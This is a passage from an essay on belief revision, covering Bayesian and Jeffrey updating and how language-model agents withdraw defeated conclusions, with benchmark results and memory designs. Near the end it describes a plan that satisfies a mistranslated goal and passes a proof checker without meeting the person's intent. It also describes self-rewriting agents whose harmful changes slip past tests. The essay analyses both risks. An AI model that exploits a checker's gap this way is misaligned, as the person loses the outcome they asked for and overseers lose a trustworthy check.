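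The robot should therefore add only "the sensor read 'closed' at ten". Its opinion about the door then stays in the revisable layer. Even the sentence about the reading could be false if the robot's memory failed, but a designer can guard against that by storing several copies. In principle, the reasoner can also learn patterns in its readings. If each reading is a new symbol that the theory does not constrain, the limiting prices predict the readings as well as Ray Solomonoff's universal method, up to a constant factor. That method favours sequences that short programs can generate.

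### Conditioning

With the readings on record, Bayesian updating shows what the robot should conclude about the door. It replaces the old probability of a sentence H with its probability given the evidence E:

P_new(H) = P_old(H | E) = P_old(H and E) / P_old(E).

This is called conditioning, and it is how the corridor robot's probability that the door is open fell from 0.90 to about 0.32 after one "closed" reading and about 0.02 after two. The calculation is shorter with odds, which start at 9 to 1. Each independent "closed" reading divides them by 19 (0.95/0.05), giving 9 to 19 and then 9 to 361. If the same speck of dust would have caused both errors, the second reading adds no information and the probability stays at about 0.32.

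Suppose the robot had instead started out certain that the door was open. Let o be "the door is open" and r be "the sensor read 'closed'", and assume that r had a nonzero probability.

1. P(o) = 1, so P(not o) = 0.
2. "Not o and r" can't be more probable than "not o", so its probability is also 0.
3. Therefore P(r) = P(o and r), since the only other way for r to be true has probability 0.
4. So P(o | r) = P(o and r) / P(r) = 1.

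The same happens after a hundred such readings, so a conditioning robot should assign probability 1 only to claims it will never need to retract. With a logical inductor, only the list is permanent, so if its price for an unproved sentence jumps to $1 by mistake, the price can still fall.

### Jeffrey's rule

Sometimes an observation changes a robot's beliefs without giving it a sentence to record. In Richard Jeffrey's example, a person looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. Before looking, he gives probabilities of 0.30 to green, 0.30 to blue and 0.40 to violet. Afterwards he gives them 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Jeffrey doubted that any sentence could capture exactly what the cloth looked like, so there is no E to condition on. His rule takes the new probabilities themselves as the input. If X₁, X₂ and so on are alternatives of which exactly one is true, then

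P_new(H) = P_new(X₁) × P_old(H | X₁) + P_new(X₂) × P_old(H | X₂) + …

Suppose the robot is late on 10% of deliveries when the door is open and on 80% when it is closed. At first the robot assigns probability 0.9 to the door being open, so its chance of being late is 17%. A blurred camera image then lowers that probability to 0.4. By Jeffrey's rule, its chance of being late becomes 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 52%. Since neither alternative has reached probability 1, a better image can reverse the change. Conditioning is the special case of Jeffrey's rule in which one alternative reaches probability 1.

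The rule can undercount accumulating evidence. If a second, independent image is just as suggestive and the robot again enters 0.4, the probability stays at 0.4, although two images should count for more than one. Judea Pearl's method of virtual evidence avoids this by specifying how far an observation shifts the odds. The first image moved the odds that the door is open from 9:1 to 2:3, a factor of 2/27. Applying the same factor again lowers the probability of an open door to about 5%.

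### Changing one's mind without new evidence

Jeffrey came to think that a rational agent need never be certain of any observation, and called this position radical probabilism. Its defenders, Demski among them, also allow an agent to change its probabilities just by thinking. The standard argument for conditioning is that a bookmaker can arrange bets on which an agent with any other updating rule is certain to lose money. But the argument assumes that the agent will become certain of one sentence from a list fixed in advance, and an agent still working out the consequences of what it knows has no such list.

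Radical probabilism is still demanding, because it requires probabilities to settle down eventually, which conditioning on a poor set of hypotheses may not achieve. Suppose a coin lands heads once, then tails 5 times, heads 25 times, tails 125 times, and so on. An agent that considers only coins with a fixed bias will roughly follow the frequency so far:

| Tosses so far | Share of heads |
|---|---|
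| 6 | 17% |
| 31 | 84% |
| 156 | 17% |
| 781 | 83% |

The reasoner's estimate of the bias keeps rising and falling. A trader could profit from these swings, so a radical probabilist eventually has to abandon the assumption that the bias is fixed, even though conditioning within its model would never lead it to do so.

Critics reply that a better Bayesian would have included the hypothesis that each toss usually matches the one before, and would have predicted this coin very well. They also think uncertain observations are a needless complication, because a program receives a definite message even from an unreliable camera. The program can condition on having received the message and estimate how often such messages are wrong. For hardware faults inside the program's own computer, they would use redundant circuits.

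Defenders of radical probabilism answer that the agent would then need a model of every way its messages can go wrong, and that conditioning has good guarantees only if the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. They also doubt that observation and reasoning can be cleanly separated, since a conclusion the agent has only partly worked out is also uncertain information. Some critics accept this but object that radical probabilism gives statisticians no practical rule to replace conditioning.

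The critics seem right about the corridor robot's sensor, which reports one of two words that the robot can store with the time. The defenders have the better case on the digit of π, because the robot's probability should change as it calculates even though no message arrives. A logical inductor can handle both cases because it keeps permanent records on its list while its probabilities change as it computes.

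### How the evidence arrived

Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, raises a different problem with conditioning. When an agent learns E, conditioning multiplies the probability of every specific way E could be true by the same factor. Yablo objects that an observation often provides some evidence about which of these ways is actual.

In his example, Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a fair coin, and we have bet that all three land heads. If a sign tells us only that Al's coin or Betty's coin landed heads, possibly both, three equally likely cases remain for those two coins, so the chance that both landed heads is 1/3 and our chance of winning is 1/6. Suppose instead that we see one of the two coins land heads but can't tell whose it is, while a curtain hides the other. The hidden coin still has a 1/2 chance of heads, so our chance of winning is 1/4. In both cases we learned that Al or Betty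 got heads, but conditioning on that sentence always gives 1/6.

Yablo proposes active conditioning, a rule that builds on Jeffrey's. The agent starts with probabilities for what the observation showed it, not for how the world is. In the second case, there is a 1/2 chance that we saw Al's coin. If we didn't, Al's coin was the hidden one and still has a 1/2 chance of heads. The probability that Al's coin landed heads is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2, or 3/4.

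An orthodox Bayesian can get the same answers by conditioning on a fuller description, such as "one of the two coins, equally likely to be either, came into view and showed heads". Yablo concedes that nothing is definitely wrong with this. But he objects that such descriptions would be bafflingly complex for a human observer, and that nobody could know in advance how probable each hypothesis was given all those details.

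The complaint has less force for a robot, which can store the camera image and its timestamp without having to put its experience into words. It still needs a model of how images depend on coins, which may be hard to build. But if it records only "Al or Betty got heads" and deletes the image, it can no longer tell whether its chance of winning is 1/6 or 1/4.

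## Language-model agents that must drop earlier conclusions

Most agents now in use are built around a language model rather than any of these logics. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. At each step, the agent's program sends the model some text, and the reply determines the next action, such as calling a tool or moving a robot. The model can change its earlier answers, but it is not guaranteed to change the right ones.

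### Weights, context and memory

Suppose the delivery robot runs on a language model. It then has three places to hold what it acts on:

- The trained weights are the numbers that training set inside the network. They make the model likely to answer that office doors are open in working hours.
- The context is the text that the program sends for the current step, such as the day's instructions and the latest readings.
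- The stored memory is a file or database that lasts from one task to the next. It might contain the note "the corridor door is open at ten".

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that spreading beliefs across several places like this makes AGM theory hard to apply.

To remove a belief from the weights, someone has to retrain the network or edit it directly. An edit should also change whatever depended on the old belief and leave unrelated beliefs alone. Hase and colleagues, as reported in *BeliefShift* (2026), think that current editing methods do neither well enough to be trusted. In any case, the robot can't retrain or edit its network in the middle of a delivery.

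Retraction in the context works differently. When the sensor reads "closed", the program adds the reading to the text, but the earlier sentence about an open door usually stays. The model then produces a new answer from the longer text, much as Reiter's default reasoner computes a new extension from a larger set of premises. But Reiter's logic defines which extensions are acceptable, whereas the model's answer depends on what it learned in training.

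The designer of a stored memory chooses what retraction does. *MoM* (2026) compares three designs using one example. An agent records that a client's budget is $30,000 and later reads that the client has raised it to $50,000. A week later, the agent's user says the $50,000 was a mistake.

- An archive keeps all three messages, and the model has to work out the current budget every time someone asks. It may not reach the same answer each time.
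- A memory that overwrites old entries has lost the $30,000 and can't bring it back.
- A memory that links each new value to the one it replaced can restore the $30,000.

*From Doyle to AGM* (2026) describes a similar choice in the theory of repeated revision, where some methods keep the full history of changes and others keep too little information to undo a change.

Correcting information in one place may not correct it elsewhere. If the robot corrects the note about the door but its context still includes a summary written from the old note, it may keep using the corridor. *Operative Contexts* calls this kind of failure silent contextual misalignment, because the outdated information invisibly guides the agent's actions.

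### Do models withdraw a defeated conclusion?

An early test borrowed a task from psychology. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, gave about 30 models problems like this one:

1. If she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library.
2. She has an essay to finish.
3. If the library stays open, she will study late in the library.

From the first two sentences, a model should conclude that she will study late. The third sentence reminds most people that the library might close, so they change their answer to "she may or may not". In other problems, the third sentence only gives another reason to study, such as having textbooks to read, and the model should keep its conclusion. The test set, Belief-R, has 1,074 problems in which the model should revise its conclusion and 670 in which it should not. At least four of five human annotators agreed on each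 answer.

Wilie and colleagues averaged accuracy over two groups of cases, those where the first conclusion should be dropped and those where it should be kept. The best models scored about 50%, the same as a program that always kept its first conclusion, which would get 0% on the first group and 100% on the second. Models that did well on one group tended to do badly on the other, and asking them to reason step by step hardly helped.

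The question in Belief-R, though, is what "necessarily had to follow" from the three sentences. In classical logic, which is monotonic, it still follows that she will study late, so a model that ignored the hint about closing time may have been reading the question as a logician would.

In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) avoided this ambiguity by stating the defaults and exceptions explicitly. They generated 900 conversations containing 18,390 questions and used a program to work out the correct answers. They invented names such as "Kitylu" and "Atool" so that a model can't rely on what it remembers about real things such as penguins. In each conversation, the model gets some general rules and answers whether a conclusion holds. It then gets one new fact at a time and answers again after each.

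Sadhu and colleagues tested nine models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. When a model had just answered "yes", they compared its accuracy after a supporting fact with its accuracy after a defeating one. The table shows the difference in percentage points for some models. In the inheritance problems, members of a category have its properties unless an exception blocks them.

| Model | Default rules | Inheritance |
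|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning | 1 | 7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 | 25 |

With default rules, GPT-5.1 revised its conclusion correctly after only 3.5% of the defeating facts. When a new fact concerned a different branch of an inheritance hierarchy and should have changed nothing, it wrongly changed its answer less than 1% of the time, so its problem was not general instability. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer in 36% of such cases. A designer who measured only one of these errors would rank the two models wrongly for many purposes.

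After each fact in the default problems, Sadhu and colleagues also asked models whether the fact had strengthened or weakened the case for the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly answered "weakened" for 95.4% of the defeating facts but gave up the conclusion for only 20.3% of them, even though it gave both answers in a single turn. Asking about the evidence first also lowered Gemma-4-31B's rate of correct "weakened" answers from 97% to 26%. So a designer can't assume that a robot that correctly explains why its belief is in doubt will stop acting on that belief.

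Extended reasoning nearly removed the problem for Qwen3-32B, but GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before answering, still had a large gap. Newer models may do better. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,440 problems about conflicting arguments. A program called an argumentation engine computed or checked the answers. In one of the twelve kinds of problem, the model receives a set of rules and an update, and must list every claim whose status changes, with its new status. Leaving out a change and adding a needless one both count as failures, so the score doesn't distinguish between them.

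The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4% of the problems completely, with 88.1% solved in the simplest third and 76.5% in the most complex third. Models often got most, but not all, of an answer right. When asked why the support for a claim had failed, Gemini 3.8 Flash earned 93.6% of the available partial credit but answered only 57.5% of the problems completely. Deveci and colleagues didn't test Anthropic's models or OpenAI's proprietary ones.

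### Memories that record reasons

After overwriting a false note, the robot must also withdraw the conclusions that depended on it. If its memory also contains "the trip takes four minutes" and "there is time for a second delivery", a "closed" reading doesn't directly contradict either one. Doyle's truth maintenance system would withdraw both, because the reasoning program had recorded what each belief depended on. A language model usually doesn't record these dependencies.

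Several recent systems have a language model reconstruct it. *PACMI* (2026) describes its design as a truth maintenance system for memories written in ordinary language. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, present a system called StateGraph, which works like this:

1. It finds the stored beliefs that a new message contradicts.
2. It looks for beliefs that might depend on them, using clues such as a shared event or the word "because".
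3. For each pair, it asks the language model whether the second belief would survive if the first were no longer valid and everything else stayed the same.
4. If the second belief would not survive, StateGraph withdraws it unless it has independent support. If the first belief was only part of the second one's support and nothing else backs it, StateGraph marks the second as uncertain.

Wang and colleagues wrote 50 test cases and measured both kinds of error:

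| Memory | Withdrew too much | Withdrew too little |
|---|---|---|
| Simple search for related notes | 31.4% | 73.5% |
| Whole history in the context | 12.1% | 33.8% |
| CUPMem, an earlier system | 10.6% | 29.6% |
| StateGraph | 5.2% | 10.8% |

Without the check for independent support, StateGraph withdrew too many beliefs in 21% of cases where it should have held back. StateGraph's advantage over CUPMem was largest when a belief was three or more steps away from the contradicted one. StateGraph took 92 seconds per case, compared with 45 for the simple search.

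This is early evidence. All the cases ran on one language model, Wang and colleagues did no significance tests, and they have no record of how many times they ran each system. The second step also found only 62.5% of the true dependencies, so StateGraph never examined the rest. Because the same language model proposes the links, judges them and looks for other support, it can make the same mistake in all three tasks.

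Wang and colleagues cite AGM but don't claim that StateGraph satisfies its postulates. Their own requirement is that no belief stays current once a belief it strictly depends on has failed and nothing else supports it. They tested whether StateGraph meets this requirement instead of proving it, and found violations in 7.6% of the relevant pairs.

Park (2026), in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, makes stronger claims for Kumiho, a system that Park's company sells. Kumiho never erases anything. It stores each item as a chain of versions and tags the current one. It revises an item by adding a version and moving the tag to it, and retracts an item by removing the tag.

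Park offers proofs that Kumiho satisfies five AGM postulates in forms suited to belief bases: Success, Inclusion, Vacuity, Consistency and Extensionality. Park also claims two postulates for contraction, Relevance and Core-Retainment, which allow an agent to drop a belief only if it helped to imply the one being given up. Whether Kumiho satisfies the two supplementary AGM postulates remains open, and Park rejects Recovery. Kumiho passed all 49 of Park's automated test scenarios.

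Park's proofs that Kumiho satisfies Relevance and Core-Retainment have gaps. Suppose one version contains both "the door is open" and "the lift works". When the robot retracts the first, Kumiho removes the tag from the whole version, so the robot also loses its belief about the lift. That belief did not help imply that the door was open, so both postulates fail. Park concedes that adding the lost belief back would not restore the retracted one, but argues that the two are sufficiently connected because they were stored together. The postulates require more than that. Both postulates would hold if each version contained a single belief.

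Kumiho violates Vacuity in Park's example of a client who used to prefer warm tones and now prefers cool ones, because it replaces the old preference with the new. In the logic that the proofs use, two different stored facts can never contradict each other, so the new preference is consistent with the old one and Vacuity requires Kumiho to keep both. The judgement that they conflict has to come from outside the logic, and in practice comes from the language model.

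Kumiho also retracts only what it has stored explicitly. If "the door is open" and "if the door is open, the trip takes four minutes" are in separate versions, retracting "the trip takes four minutes" leaves both premises in place, and together they still imply it. Park accepts this so that the system never has to compute logical consequences. A separate function can follow recorded dependencies to find conclusions that may need rechecking.

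Park's headline results instead measure how well an agent uses what it was told in long conversations. Kumiho scored 93.3% on 401 questions in one such test, LoCoMo-Plus. When the team that created the test repeated the experiment, it got scores in the mid-80s.

### A language model with a proof checker

A language model can also work with a fixed deductive core. Proof assistants such as Lean include a small program, the kernel, that checks every step of a formal proof. The model suggests a proof, and if the kernel rejects it, the model can use the error message to try again. The model and kernel correspond to Fallenstein and Soares's untrusted suggester and its verifier. The model can be wrong hundreds of times without harm, because only proofs that pass the check count.

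The argumentation engine in Deveci and colleagues' test plays a similar role. In half of the tasks, the model has to change a set of rules or preferences so that, for example, a rejected claim becomes justified. The engine applies the change, recomputes which claims are justified, and checks the result. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by rewarding it when its answers passed the engine's check. Its success rate on new problems that required such changes rose from 24.4% to 80%. On tasks that required it to analyse a set of arguments, the rate rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%.

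A checker can reward a right answer only if the model produces one. On one type of problem, the engine rewarded 1 of 2,480 attempts during training, and the trained model never solved that type in the evaluation. The model's score on Belief-R also barely changed, from 49.9% before training to 49.6% after. Before and after training, it almost never revised a conclusion when it should have.

Wilie and colleagues suggest combining language models with symbolic solvers to improve belief revision. Their library problem shows that the solver would still depend on the model to translate the premises correctly. Let E be "she has an essay", O "the library stays open" and S "she will study late". A direct translation gives the premises E → S, E and O → S. From these, a proof checker will confirm S, the conclusion that most people withdraw. The proof is valid, but the first premise is wrong, because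 the speaker meant that she will study late if she has an essay and nothing prevents it. If the model instead translates that premise as (E and O) → S, the checker no longer accepts a proof of S, but only because the model made the retraction before the checker started.

The checker also can't verify that a theorem states what someone wanted. Suppose a person asks the robot to get the parcel to the office by ten, and the model translates this as "if the robot reaches the office, it does so by ten". A plan to stay in the charging dock satisfies that statement, so the checker will accept the proof.

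Deveci and colleagues can check translations automatically because they start from a formal theory, describe it in words, and compare the model's translation with the original. They also compared their engine with an independently written one, and none of the overall scores they recomputed changed by more than 0.1 percentage points, which is good evidence that the engine follows its definitions. A robot in an unfamiliar building has no original theory to compare with, and the kernel accepts a false axiom about the door just as it accepts a true one.

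### Changing code on the evidence of tests

The agent that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described replaces its own code only after proving that the replacement achieves its goal. The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a system of language-model coding agents that rewrite their own code, drops that requirement. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), it replaces the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needed with empirical validation, which means it tests the new agent and looks at the results.

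The system keeps an archive of agents. In each round it selects some of them as parents, and each parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent. The system adds some of the new agents to the archive and discards the rest. Because the archive also holds older agents, the system can go back to one of them if a change turns out badly and branch off in another direction.

Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because no agent has to prove anything about its successor. But risk accumulates with each accepted change, which is why Yudkowsky wanted proofs. Suppose one proposed change in ten is harmful, and the tests catch 95% of the harmful changes and pass all the others. About 0.55% of the accepted changes are then harmful. If the changes are independent, a series of 100 accepted changes has only about a 57% chance of containing no harmful one. Going back to an earlier agent helps if someone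 notices the harm and it can still be undone, but it can't repair a parcel that the robot has already dropped down the stairs.

A good test result may also be a poor guide to which agent should be the next parent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

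The Darwin Gödel Machine also has a fixed part, though not a deductive one. Its agents can rewrite their own code, but not the process that maintains the archive and chooses the parents. This resembles the less ambitious goal of a capable learning system beneath a fixed top level. The system's designers left changes to the fixed process for future work. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* lists two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, in which the self-modification procedure is itself editable.
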